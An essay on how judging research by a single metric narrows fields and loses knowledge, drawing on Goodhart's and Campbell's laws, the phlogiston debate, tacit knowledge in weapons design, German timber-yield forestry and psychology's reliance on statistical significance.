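# How research communities narrow their priorities and lose prior knowledge when judged by a single metric

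## What it means to judge a field by one metric, and how knowledge is lost

Funders, journals and employers judge a research field by a single metric when they let one number, or one yes-or-no test, decide which of its work counts as success. The number may be an error rate, a journal's rank or a yield of timber. Single metrics make progress easy to see and compare, and some fields have advanced fastest under them. But a method whose merits the metric doesn't measure can lose its funding, journals and students, and eventually the people who knew how to use it.

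*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) recounts the sociologist Peter Blau's findings about a government employment office. When supervisors rated staff by the number of cases each handled, staff rushed interviews and made poor placements. Slower interviews matched people to jobs better, but the case count didn't measure this. When supervisors counted the people placed instead, staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help.

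A metric of this kind can lead to two different outcomes, narrowing and knowledge loss. Narrowing is a fall in the variety of questions, methods or aims that a field pursues. Knowledge loss is the disappearance of records, working methods or aims that a field once had, so that recovering them takes new work. The employment office narrowed but did not necessarily lose knowledge, because an interviewer who remembered the slow interview could have gone back to it once the counting stopped. Thirty years later, with everyone who had ever conducted one retired, that might no longer be true. A field can also lose knowledge without narrowing, if it pursues as many lines of work as before but the last two people with a particular skill leave.

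Nor is narrowing a fault in itself. Astronomers once cast horoscopes for a living. Astronomy narrowed when they stopped, and rightly.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known warning about metrics began as an aside about the money supply. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the stock of money to help control inflation. Each country chose the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was especially bad for the aggregate the bank had chosen. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed this at a conference in Sydney that year. In the resulting paper, *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), he wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon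 it ...".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog's reprint of his later account, Goodhart calls his law a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. He grants that the oil shock and the property bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he was struck that the ones chosen as targets fared worst.

Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Using the regularity for control changes those institutions. Goodhart describes two ways it can then break down. People under control change their behaviour to hit the target, and the authorities who set the target may ignore manipulation they notice because they want to report success. The second matters as much as the first in research, because a funder that has adopted a metric is not a neutral judge of whether it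 still works.

The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Writers often credit it to Goodhart, as Wu, Kittur and colleagues (2022) do in *Metrics and mechanisms*. Strathern's claim is stronger than Goodhart's, since he wrote only that regularities "tend" to collapse. It is safer to say that a measure people use as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe several distinct ways in which pushing harder on a metric stops helping or begins to do harm.

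The American psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar idea while working on the evaluation of social programmes, and presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974. He argued, in what is known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first claim is close to Goodhart's law, but the second goes further because it concerns damage to the activity as well as the number.

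Both halves appear in his account of an experiment in Texarkana, where outside contractors gave extra teaching to disadvantaged children and were paid according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the children the answers to items on the final test, so the scores no longer measured attainment and the lessons were worse. His Soviet examples, which he takes from earlier reviews, are closer to narrowing. Factories given a target in monetary value made only one product, to avoid stopping the line to retool. A nail factory made its largest nails when its target was set by weight and its smallest when the target was set by number.

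Campbell admits that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. He also names some indicators that seemed fairly resistant in the United States, including the census and the cost-of-living index, and wants someone to study why.

Neither law fully covers narrowing, because a reliable metric can narrow a field as much as a corrupted one. Suppose a score keeps tracking accuracy and nobody cheats, so Goodhart's law doesn't apply. If accuracy is the only thing anyone scores, a method that people valued because they could understand how it reached its answers will still lose.

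### Organic and formal evaluation

Scientists judged each other's work long before anyone scored it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call this older practice "organic" evaluation, in contrast to "formal" evaluation. Typically, three to five reviewers decide whether a paper should be published. The rest of the field then judges it by building on it or ignoring it, with nobody in charge of the process. Readers weigh competing values, including novelty, robustness, cost and efficiency, so no single number could represent "best". This process is slow, and how long it will take is unpredictable. Some claims that excite everyone at first turn out to be weak once other laboratories try to use them.

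Formal evaluation needs a central body to decide what counts. It reduces the many values used to judge research to one or a few, and it standardises procedure so that laboratories have less room to argue over whether a result is a success. Koch and Peterson give the example of a microbiologist who studies a class of bacteria. Colleagues can take years to settle what the work is worth without doing harm, but once it becomes the basis of a treatment, people want a clear answer soon. Most fields use both formal and informal evaluation, for different projects.

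Organic evaluation can leave outsiders, and sometimes the field itself, unsure whether there is any progress at all, and a funder who waits for consensus may never see it. Formal evaluation gives immediate feedback, but whoever chooses the metric builds particular values into it, and researchers give up part of their power to decide what counts as good work.

Koch and Peterson argue that the field of artificial intelligence made its most dramatic progress after it gave up that power, and largely because it did, while approaches other than deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) lost ground. They call the result a monoculture, a field in which nearly all work follows one approach. The term comes from farming, where growing a single crop can be very productive but reduces variety.

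### Kuhn loss

A field can lose something of value even when it is judged slowly and by many criteria. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued that when one theory replaces another, the new theory often cannot, at least at first, explain or do everything the old one could. Philosophers call this Kuhn loss. Their usual example is late eighteenth-century chemistry.

Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) explained burning by phlogiston, an ingredient that combustible things contain and give off when they burn. A metal roasted in air turns to a dull powder, its calx, which a modern chemist would call an oxide. According to Stahl the metal has lost its phlogiston, so that

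metal = calx + phlogiston.

Heat the calx with charcoal, which is rich in phlogiston, and the metal comes back. This works.

Now, metals resemble one another far more than their calxes do. They shine, they conduct heat, and a smith can beat most of them into shape. Stahl's scheme supplies a reason: every metal contains phlogiston, and the shared ingredient accounts for the shared character. Antoine Lavoisier turned the composition round. In his chemistry the metal is the simple substance, and

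calx = metal + oxygen.

Without phlogiston, copper and tin have no ingredient in common, and their likeness goes unexplained. *The Kuhn-loss Thesis and the Case of Phlogiston Theory* (Vihalemm, 2000) quotes Kuhn's conclusion that the reform ended by depriving chemistry "of some actual and much potential explanatory power". Chemists had no good substitute explanation until twentieth-century physicists traced the common properties of metals to electrons that move freely through the solid.

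This probably mattered little compared with what Lavoisier's chemistry could do. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues for the gains, and Chang sets out his argument in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* before attacking it. The argument rests mainly on weight. A calx weighs more than the metal it came from, which is hard to explain if the metal has only lost something. The chemist Richard Kirwan tried to rescue phlogiston by supposing that the calx also takes up water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). But experimenters could get no fixed air out of a calx unless it contained carbon as an impurity, and Kirwan gave the theory up. Kitcher judges that by the mid-1780s Lavoisier's account dealt with a far wider range of results than any version of phlogiston theory.

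Chang objects that this account focuses on one side's failures. Lavoisier thought oxygen was what made substances acidic, although muriatic acid (now called hydrochloric acid) contains none. He also thought the heat of a fire came from oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns well without any around it. Henry Cavendish, as careful an experimenter as any of them, judged in 1784 that phlogiston explained "all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" principle.

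The complaint is fair, but it supports the phlogiston explanation of metals less than one might hope. Blumenthal and Ladyman point out that Cavendish was defending his own version of the theory, in which both metals and calxes contained phlogiston. If so, the presence of phlogiston no longer distinguishes a metal from its calx, and so no longer explains why metals are alike. The version that could stand up to Lavoisier was not obviously the one that explained the metals. That explanation was limited anyway, since it gave metals something in common but offered no way to predict which alloys would form or how they would behave.

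Scholars also dispute what kind of loss this was. Vihalemm accepts that chemistry lost its explanatory "principles", but he attributes the loss to the shift from pre-scientific natural philosophy to science, not the shift from phlogiston to oxygen. Klein (2014) denies that the phlogistic systems and Lavoisier's belonged to different theoretical traditions, which would make the break smaller than the standard example requires.

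The phlogiston case only loosely resembles judging a field by a single metric, because nobody ranked chemical theories by a score. Lavoisier's chemists did use weight as their test of what a substance was made of, and weighing substances cannot explain why copper and tin both shine.

### Records, methods and aims

The chemists lost an aim when they stopped expecting a theory of composition to explain why metals are alike. They kept the method, since anyone could go on heating calxes with charcoal whatever they believed was happening in the crucible. They also kept the records. Joseph Priestley's volumes on air and Carl Wilhelm Scheele's papers can still be read, and Chang draws from them several results that Lavoisier's allies brushed aside, such as Scheele's report that sugar helps acid dissolve the mineral he called manganese.

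A field can lose records, aims or methods, and the remedies differ. It loses records, which include documents, data, specimens and program code, when someone discards them or can no longer read them, and one surviving copy is enough to restore them. It loses an aim when people no longer think a question is worth asking. The old papers may still be in every university library, but nobody will recover the aim until someone has a reason to read them. Methods are the hardest to recover, because a written description is often not enough to carry one out.

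The missing part is tacit knowledge, skill that people pass on by working together and that nobody has fully written down. The usual example is riding a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, asked how far the design of nuclear weapons depends on it. Nuclear weapons are a hard test of whether tacit knowledge matters, because much of the physics is public, governments have given the work the highest priority, and it is widely believed that the bomb cannot be uninvented.

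Part of their evidence is that good physicists badly underestimated the job. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs, because he thought the design work would be too easy. The laboratory needed several thousand staff, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recall in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the study. The attempts to copy the bomb are stronger evidence. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers tried simply to reproduce it, and took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain also began by copying. Although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, the British effort took longer than the original and led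 to a significantly different design.

MacKenzie reports in *Knowing Machines* that the two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, discussing only unclassified matters. By then the computer programs that modelled explosions had up to a million lines. The designers insisted that they still needed human judgement to use the programs. In 1995 the United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling fast as people retired.

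Because tacit knowledge is hard to pass on, Mackenzie and Spinardi infer that it could easily vanish, but none of this evidence shows it dying out. They acknowledge that the Soviet Union was also delayed by having to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war. And weapons designers have an interest in being seen as irreplaceable. Mackenzie and Spinardi claim only that the evidence is strongly suggestive. They concede that a revived programme would know from its predecessors how hard the task is, could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route to a crude weapon.

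Still, the mechanism is plausible well beyond weapons. MacKenzie argues that after a pause of perhaps two generations, newcomers would have the drawings, reports and surviving hardware, but would have to reinvent the technology rather than copy it. He compares this to flint knapping. Some archaeologists believe they have recaptured the skill of Palaeolithic toolmakers, but they can check only to a limited extent whether they knap as the toolmakers did.

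A metric can cause such a pause in the use of a method without anyone intending or ordering it. If the method's results score badly for long enough, supervisors steer students elsewhere, and then the last people who can make it work retire. Nothing appears to be missing until they do. However, measurement does not always work against tacit skill. Nuclear tests allowed weapons designers to show that their judgement was sound, and many of them were apprehensive about relying on computer simulation alone in the future.

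### Questions to put to each case

Complaints that a metric has impoverished a field are easy to make, and they often come from people who used a method that scored worse on it. Four questions help to test them.

Researchers who chose a metric themselves can abandon it when it stops being useful. They have less freedom to do so when a ministry or funder chose it, and the funder may have its own reasons to keep reporting success.

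A description of what the field dropped should include whether it was a record, a method or an aim, and whether it vanished or only became rare.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the abandoned knowledge was worse or had value that the metric didn't measure. The metric can't settle this, because the score would be low either way. Settling it requires evidence by some other standard, such as a harm that appeared later or a task that the score didn't include. The slow interview had unmeasured value, since placements suffered without it. Phlogiston on the whole did not, although one of the questions it answered was a good one.

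Some methods that fall out of favour survive in a protected niche, meaning a journal, a funder or a small community with its own standards, and some later return to wider use. A return counts in a method's favour, but it doesn't prove that critics were wrong at the time, because conditions change and a method that deserved to be dropped in one decade can deserve to be used in another. Failure to return proves even less, since the method may have been useless or there may be nobody left who could show its use.

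## German forestry judged by timber yield

In the second half of the eighteenth century, officials in Prussia, Saxony and other German states began to judge a forest by the volume of wood it could supply every year without being depleted. This number mattered to the princes' treasuries because forests were among a prince's largest assets, and his subjects needed wood to heat houses, smelt iron and build ships. The Seven Years' War (1756–63) had left many of these forests in very poor condition. Henry Lowood's "The Calculating Forester", a chapter in Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990), quotes surveyors who worked in the Palatinate between 1767 and 1776 and described places where "hardly a single bird can fly from tree to tree".

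Few foresters of the time could have produced the number. Most were employed as gamekeepers or huntsmen, and Prussia gave such posts to retired soldiers. The new officials had studied the cameral sciences, a university training in state finance and administration that Prussia introduced in 1727. It usually included mathematics. These officials devised the metric themselves, but they worked for a treasury and had little say in what it was for. Lowood calls their approach decidedly German. *Der 'deutsche Wald' als Produkt eines transnationalen Wissenstransfers?* disputes a purely national origin, citing, among other evidence, German translations of the French writer Duhamel du Monceau in the 1760s.

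### From counting trees to planning a century of felling

Foresters already rationed cutting by area. They decided how many years a wood should grow between fellings, divided the wood into that number of equal areas and cut one each year. This worked reasonably well for coppice, in which trees regrow from the stump within a short cycle, but badly for tall timber, because equal areas can produce very unequal amounts of wood over many decades. The treasury also could not tell from the acreage how much wood to expect.

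Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began to campaign for measuring the wood itself. His assistants walked through the forest side by side, a few yards apart, carrying nails of several colours. Each man judged the size of every tree he passed and hammered in a nail of the matching colour. In the evening they counted the nails they had left, and so knew how many trees of each size they had passed. If *n*₁ is the number of trees in the first size class and *v*₁ the wood that Beckmann expected from one such tree, the forest holds

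*V* = *n*₁*v*₁ + *n*₂*v*₂ + *n*₃*v*₃ + …

Beckmann knew his values of *v* from experience. Carl Christoph Oettelt, a surveyor, preferred to calculate them, and treated a tree as a cone. A cone of base diameter *d* and height *h* has the volume

*V* = π*d*²*h* / 12.

Foresters had commonly valued a tree in proportion to its diameter. Oettelt's formula showed that a tree twice as thick as another of the same height contains four times as much wood, so the old rule badly undervalued large trees. Oettelt also chopped up stacks of cordwood to measure the air in them, and found 14 to 18 cubic feet of empty space in a stack of about 110 cubic feet. Heinrich Wilhelm Döbel, a respected forestry writer of the previous generation, had thought such exactness pointless, since "you don't measure wood like you do gold".

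In 1804 Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school, set out a full procedure for his students to estimate the timber in a forest. A surveyor mapped the forest and measured its area. Foresters measured the trees on a sample plot and used the averages to describe a *Normalbaum*, or standard tree. They could also take the standard tree from "experience tables", which gave, for example, the volume of a typical sixty-year-old pine on good soil according to its height and girth. They multiplied the standard tree's volume to estimate the timber in a stand and then in the whole forest, and used growth rates to estimate future volumes. Cotta trusted the tables more than calculations that treated a tree as a cone, because real trees have branches. He wanted foresters to know the tables so well that they would remember the right entry when they saw a tree.

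The last step was a plan for felling. Its aim was sustained yield, which Georg Ludwig Hartig, the most dogmatic of these writers, defined as the greatest possible constant volume of wood. Suppose foresters want to fell trees at 100 years old. In the simplest case they divide the forest into 100 equally productive plots, with trees aged one year on the first, two years on the second and so on. Each year they fell the oldest plot and replant it. If the forest has area *A*, the rotation (the time from planting to felling) is *T* years, and mature trees hold a volume *v* on each unit of area, the annual harvest is

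*Y* = *Av* / *T*.

The timber yield stays constant only if the new trees on every plot grow as well as the ones before them. Real plans were less regular, since foresters grouped trees into broader age classes and allowed for differences in soil. Hartig drew up a plan that ran into the twenty-first century.

A varied forest made these sums harder. Hartig told foresters to ignore "arbitrary" details, and Johann Wilhelm Hossfeld, a mathematician, claimed that a dozen or so careful observations could replace years of counting. They argued that differences between individual trees cancel out in the total. Random differences do, but a consistent error, such as overlooking that the soil becomes poorer with each crop, remains. Cotta saw part of the problem when he asked how anyone could presume to calculate a future that depended on "a thousand accidental events".

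### What officials left out of the records

The political scientist James C. Scott, drawing on Lowood, gives the best-known account of what these records omitted in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Villagers fed leaves to their animals, gathered fruit, and used twigs for bedding and kindling. They used bark and roots for medicine and for tanning leather. These uses brought the treasury little revenue, so officials left them out of the tables. Officials counted firewood by the cord but not the sticks households gathered for themselves, and they took an interest in game only as far as the prince's gamekeepers did.

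Foresters also had to deal with customary rights. Lowood notes that traditional privileges, such as grazing animals and collecting fallen nuts, had long discouraged anyone from defining exactly what a forest was. Farmer (2013), reviewing Joachim Radkau's *Wood*, describes the older system as a "low forest" in which animals grazed among coppiced trees. Wood courts, user rights and local hierarchies regulated it. State foresters replaced this system with a guarded "high forest" of tall timber grown on long rotations.

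Any harm began when foresters planted forests to suit the calculation, since an incomplete record alone need not damage a forest. A stand of one species, all of one age, is the easiest to measure, predict and fell. In Lowood's account, nineteenth-century foresters turned the standard tree from an abstraction into a reality, and the forest that Cotta had chosen as his example changed over the decades from a ragged patchwork into a chessboard. Scott reports that largely coniferous forests, often of only Norway spruce or Scots pine, replaced forests in which about three-quarters of the trees had been broadleaved. Spruces drop no acorns for pigs, and little grass grows in their shade. Cattle eat and trample seedlings, so foresters had a reason to keep them out. Lanz writes that scientific forestry treated other species, animals and human inhabitants as external to production, to be reduced or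 eliminated.

In the employment office that Blau studied, a count changed how staff worked. The foresters went further and remade the forests they were counting, though slowly and never completely. Grewe (2011) finds that farming populations often strongly resisted the new system, and that in many places foresters could enforce it only once industrialisation had begun. Scott also accepts that storms, insects and villagers kept the forest well short of its planned design.

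### How later rotations grew

According to Scott, the first crop of planted conifers grew very well because it drew on soil that the old forest had enriched over a long time. He says later crops did worse, with production falling by 20 to 30 per cent. He takes this figure from the German forester Richard Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany* (1968), a 52-page general survey. Plochmann writes that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly lowered a site by one or two of the classes foresters use to grade growing conditions. In the passage Scott quotes, Plochmann calls this a well-known fact and gives no measurements.

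The forestry literature is more cautious. In a review for the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO), Evans found few cases of demonstrable and widespread decline from one crop to the next, after excluding dieback that foresters attribute to pollution or disease. Spruce in Saxony is one of his three main examples. The forester Eilhard Wiedemann reported in the 1920s that large areas of second- and third-rotation spruce there were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Evans places them in "lower Saxony", which suggests the modern state of that name, but the title of Wiedemann's study, *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen* (1925), refers to the middle and lower elevations of Saxony's state forests. The Saxon finance ministry commissioned the study, so it was at least willing to investigate its own metric.

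The elevation matters because Norway spruce is mainly a mountain tree in Germany. If it failed mostly on low ground, foresters may have planted it in the wrong places, which is a different mistake from growing it repeatedly. Wiedemann's work also covers only one species in part of one state, so Plochmann's figure of 20 to 30 per cent may not hold for German forests in general.

The shortage of other examples is hard to interpret. The FAO points out that few plantations anywhere have reached a second rotation, and fewer a third. Foresters have mostly compared rotations where they already suspected trouble, which makes decline look more common than it is. But they often recorded the locations of old sample plots badly, so they could easily miss a small decline. Powers (1999) reports that better breeding, planting and tending have raised plantation yields worldwide to their highest level ever,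 but that managers still have to show they can sustain those yields.

Scott also writes that the Germans needed a new word, *Waldsterben* (forest death), for the worst cases. This conflates two episodes. The *Waldsterben* scenarios date from the early 1980s, when air pollution was the main suspected cause. According to Kandler's *Vierzehn Jahre Waldschadensdiskussion* (1994), later surveys did not confirm them. The condition of tree crowns varied by region and year, but growth did not fall generally. Pretzsch cites several studies that show faster forest growth in many northern regions. Faster overall growth is difficult to reconcile with a forest dying of monoculture, though it doesn't rule out local soil damage, which a change in climate, for instance, could hide.

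The instability of dense spruce stands is firmer evidence against the volume target. Noltensmeier (2014) describes stands that foresters managed for maximum volume by planting trees close together and removing at most the weak, bent and dead ones. These stands held a great deal of good timber but were at high risk of loss to snow and wind. From 1905, several leading foresters argued for heavy thinning early on. They accepted that this would reduce the volume and give the timber more branches and more taper, but they expected healthier, more stable trees that would earn more. Wiedemann had joined them by 1936. By their reasoning, maximum volume was a poor target even for an owner who cared only about selling wood.

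### Loss of knowledge, or a choice among uses

Whether the planted forest was a decline depends partly on what it replaced. Scott starts from a diverse old-growth forest, but Grewe describes woodlands that people had farmed intensively for centuries, and the Palatinate surveyors described ruined forests. The German forester Franz Heske, writing for Americans in 1938, credited nineteenth-century forestry with turning "depleted, abused woods" into well-managed forests with steadily increasing yields. Heske was promoting the system, and higher timber yields don't show that villagers were better off. Still, the method was meant to raise yields, and it did so for a long time.

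The severity of the wood shortage is less certain. Radkau (1996), in *Wood and Forestry in German History*, treats the environmental significance of the many alarms about "wood famine" as an open question. Farmer reads Radkau's later book as calling the famine a crisis of institutions rather than of ecology. If so, the state's takeover was harder to justify than its officials claimed, though some woods were in ruins.

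Foresters still knew other ways to grow trees. By the late nineteenth century, damage to monocultures had led some in the profession to oppose them openly, and Karl Gayer was calling for a return to nature. In 1886 he argued that mixed forests produced more timber, and more valuable timber, than pure stands. Alfred Möller made even stronger claims in 1922. Wiedemann had documented the failure of pure spruce in Saxony but thought such claims too optimistic. The dispute was over which forest gave the better yield, and hardly anyone questioned yield as the aim. Lowood observes that the doctrine of sustained yield remained sacrosanct.

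Foresters narrowed what they grew, but there is little sign that they forgot how to grow anything else. Gayer's books and the foresters who agreed with him kept that knowledge available. For the most part, the state chose one use of the forest over others, and much of the harm fell on villagers, who resisted because they knew what they were losing.

Much of the villagers' knowledge of the woods was tacit, such as which bark to strip for medicine or how many cattle a wood could feed before it stopped regrowing. Families that no longer had access to the woods had less reason to teach it. Some of it probably disappeared, but nobody can say how much, because officials tracked timber yield over the decades and never recorded what villagers knew.

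German forestry has taken up some of the excluded aims again. Federal forest law now protects the ecological and recreational value of forests as well as the economic one. Seeling's *Transformation of plantation forests* (2001) reported that German foresters were widely discussing how to convert even-aged pure spruce stands, while sawmills worried about the quality of the wood they would get. Conversion takes decades, and spruce still covers 2.3 million hectares, second only to pine. Timber-Online's *The future of the German spruce* (2025) reports that the stock of spruce fell by 17 per cent between 2012 and 2022, and links the decline to the climate.

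## Psychology judged by statistical significance

Between about 1940 and 1960, American psychologists began to judge an experiment by whether its result was "statistically significant", which usually meant a p-value below 0.05. They borrowed the method from agricultural statistics, and their own textbook writers and journal editors made it a condition for publication, without the pressure from a treasury that German foresters had faced.

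### The p-value

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether people remember more words if they picture each one. Ten people learn one list while picturing the words and a similar list without picturing them, and nine of them remember more words from the list they pictured. The null hypothesis is that picturing makes no difference, so each person is equally likely to do better on either list (ignoring ties). The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a result at least as lopsided as this one.

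There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely patterns for ten people. In ten of them exactly nine people do better with pictures, and in one all ten do. Another eleven are as lopsided in the other direction, so

*p* = 2 × (10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.021.

This is below 0.05, so the result is significant. If one fewer person had done better with pictures, eight instead of nine, *p* would have been 2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.109, and the result would not have been significant.

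Many researchers misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It also doesn't measure the size of an effect. If 5,100 out of 10,000 people did better with pictures, the p-value would be about 0.047, so the result would be significant even though the advantage is trivial. An advantage of eight people out of ten is large but not significant.

The British statistician Ronald Fisher developed these tests largely at an agricultural research station, where he worked from 1919 to 1933. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (Ting, 2026) describes how Fisher first offered 0.05 as a rule of thumb. He took a significant result as a reason to investigate further and an insignificant one as inconclusive. By 1956 he insisted that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for every circumstance.

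Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson instead wanted a rule for choosing between two precisely stated hypotheses. The researcher decides in advance how often to risk rejecting a true null hypothesis, say 5 times in 100, and then rejects the null hypothesis whenever *p* is 0.05 or lower. This controls the error rate over many decisions but doesn't show whether any particular decision is right. Ting points out that the researcher also needs a good idea beforehand of how large the effect might be. Researchers studying something new rarely have this knowledge, though factory inspectors often do.

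### How the threshold became a condition for publication

Psychologists ended up with a mixture of the two systems. Gigerenzer (2016) blames textbook writers, whose bestsellers from the 1940s onward silently merged the rival methods into one that readers could apply mechanically. Arshinoff (2024), in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing as the Gold Standard*, names three early textbooks of this kind, by E. F. Lindquist (1940), Helen Walker (1943) and Quinn McNemar (1949). Gigerenzer and David Murray call the years from 1940 to 1955 psychology's "inference revolution".

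Earlier psychologists often printed their data in full with simple descriptive statistics, and colleagues judged the work by looser criteria such as plausibility. But *Making Psychology “Count”* describes psychologists who were already using cut-offs around 1904. They divided the difference between two averages by a measure of its error and argued over how large the ratio had to be, but had not settled on one procedure or threshold.

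Raymond Hubbard and Patricia Ryan sampled articles from 12 journals of the American Psychological Association. Laws (2013) reports in *Negativland* that they found the share using statistical tests rose from 17 per cent in the 1920s to almost 90 per cent by the 1960s, then rose slowly to 91.7 per cent in the 1970s, 92.6 per cent in the 1980s and 93.9 per cent in 1990–98. These figures include tests older than p-values, which Arshinoff notes did not appear in half of the articles until the 1950s.

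Ting attributes this to the growth of universities after the war. More than two million veterans entered American colleges with government support, and there were far too few trained statisticians to teach them. The statistician Harold Hotelling complained in 1948 that people without specialist training were teaching statistics from textbooks copied from one another. In Canada, Arshinoff reports, Queen's University gave one-year teaching contracts to people with only a master's or even a bachelor's degree. Teachers with so little training could still pass on a fixed procedure.

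This explains the method's spread better than its start, since the first of the textbooks came out before the veterans arrived. Psychologists had also long wanted to be seen as scientists, and Science News' *How the strange idea of ‘statistical significance’ was born* describes their envy of physicists after the Manhattan Project.

Arthur Melton, who had edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology* for twelve years, wrote in 1962 that he had been reluctant to publish results significant only at the 0.05 level, and preferred 0.01. Walster (1970) called significance "a virtual prerequisite" for publication in the social sciences.

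### Sterling's count

Walster relied on evidence from Theodore Sterling, who published a survey of four psychology journals in 1959. Sterling found 294 articles that used significance tests, and 286 of them (97.3 per cent) reported rejecting the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. He found no articles that repeated an earlier published study.

Good theories alone could not explain such a high success rate, because psychologists' experiments were too small. Jacob Cohen calculated in 1962 that typical studies in one leading journal had about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. So even if every hypothesis had been right and every effect medium-sized, about half of the tests should have failed to reach significance.

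Sterling saw what could follow. Suppose that 20 researchers independently look for an effect that doesn't exist. The probability that at least one gets a significant result is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If several researchers test for an effect that doesn't exist, one who gets a statistically significant result by chance can publish it. The others leave their results unpublished, and since journals print hardly any replications, the error stays in the literature.

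Authors do much of this filtering. In a survey Laws cites, psychologists who studied whether therapy worked had submitted 82 per cent of their studies in which clients improved, but only 43 per cent of those in which clients did not. In the end, journals published 66 per cent of the favourable studies and 22 per cent of the others. *Publication Decisions Revisited* (Sterling, Rosenbaum and Weinkam, 1995) examined 11 journals and found that little had changed. According to Laws, psychologists in 1986–87 still rejected the null hypothesis in well over 90 per cent of articles, compared with 85 per cent in medical journals.

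Some researchers also changed how they reached significance, as Goodhart's law would suggest. If a psychologist tests the data at five evenly spaced points during collection and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of finding an effect that isn't there rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. According to Laws, a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec put the share of psychologists who had kept collecting data to reach significance at 71 per cent. Most of them probably saw nothing wrong with it, and Smaldino and McElreath have modelled how such habits can spread without anyone intending to cheat.

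### What an average hides

Many of psychology's best-known findings came from studying one or a few individuals closely. Science News mentions Wolfgang Köhler's apes, Jean Piaget's children and Ivan Pavlov's dogs. A standard significance test is poorly suited to such work because it compares group averages and treats differences between individuals as error, which the researcher can offset by adding more people.

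Psychologists, however, were already coming to favor group averages before they adopted the p-value. *The triumph of the aggregate* (1990), a chapter of Kurt Danziger's *Constructing the Subject*, traces how the type of research he calls "Galtonian" became dominant in the first half of the twentieth century. Francis Galton had measured large numbers of people and compared their scores, whereas Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig had treated each trained observer as a separate case. The significance test gave psychologists another reason to keep using group averages.

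An average can badly misrepresent the individuals it summarises. Murray Sidman pointed this out for learning experiments in 1952, and William Estes analysed the problem in 1956. For example, five learners might each try the same task six times. Each fails (0) until they learn the task and then always succeeds (1), but each learns it on a different trial.

| Learner | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Trial 5 | Trial 6 |
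|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

The average rises steadily, as if people learned this task a little at a time. Nobody did.

With more learners the average can take the familiar shape of a textbook learning curve. If everyone who has not yet learned has the same chance *c* of getting it on each trial, the share who have learned by trial *t* is

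1 − (1 − *c*)*ᵗ*.

With *c* = 0.2 this gives 0.20 after one trial, 0.36 after two, 0.49 after three and 0.89 after ten. A group whose members all improve gradually, each closing a fifth of the remaining gap on every trial, produces the same curve. A researcher can tell the two theories apart by plotting each learner separately, but not by averaging over more participants.

The problem also occurs in real data. Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam reported in 2004 that in several standard conditioning experiments most animals learned abruptly, while the group curves rose smoothly. *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018) compared correlations within each person over time with correlations across people, and found that the variance was up to four times larger in individuals than in groups.

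Estes did not reject averaging. A theory about individuals also implies something about the average, which a researcher can work out and test. A group average is also the right number for some purposes, such as deciding which of two reading schemes a school district should buy.

### Effect sizes and replication

Psychologists could publish a paper without reporting how large an effect was, even though measures of effect size were available while the significance test was spreading. *A History of Effect Size Indices* (Huberty, 2002) dates these measures to about 1940, or a century earlier under a broader definition.

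Schmidt (1996) argued that relying on significance tests slows the growth of cumulative knowledge. If a typical study has an even chance of detecting a real effect, ten studies will yield about five significant results and five nonsignificant ones. Anyone who sorts them into successes and failures will see a contradiction and may look for its cause, even though all ten could be estimating the same modest effect. Schmidt wanted individual studies to report estimates with confidence intervals (ranges of values compatible with the data) and reviewers to combine studies by meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of results).

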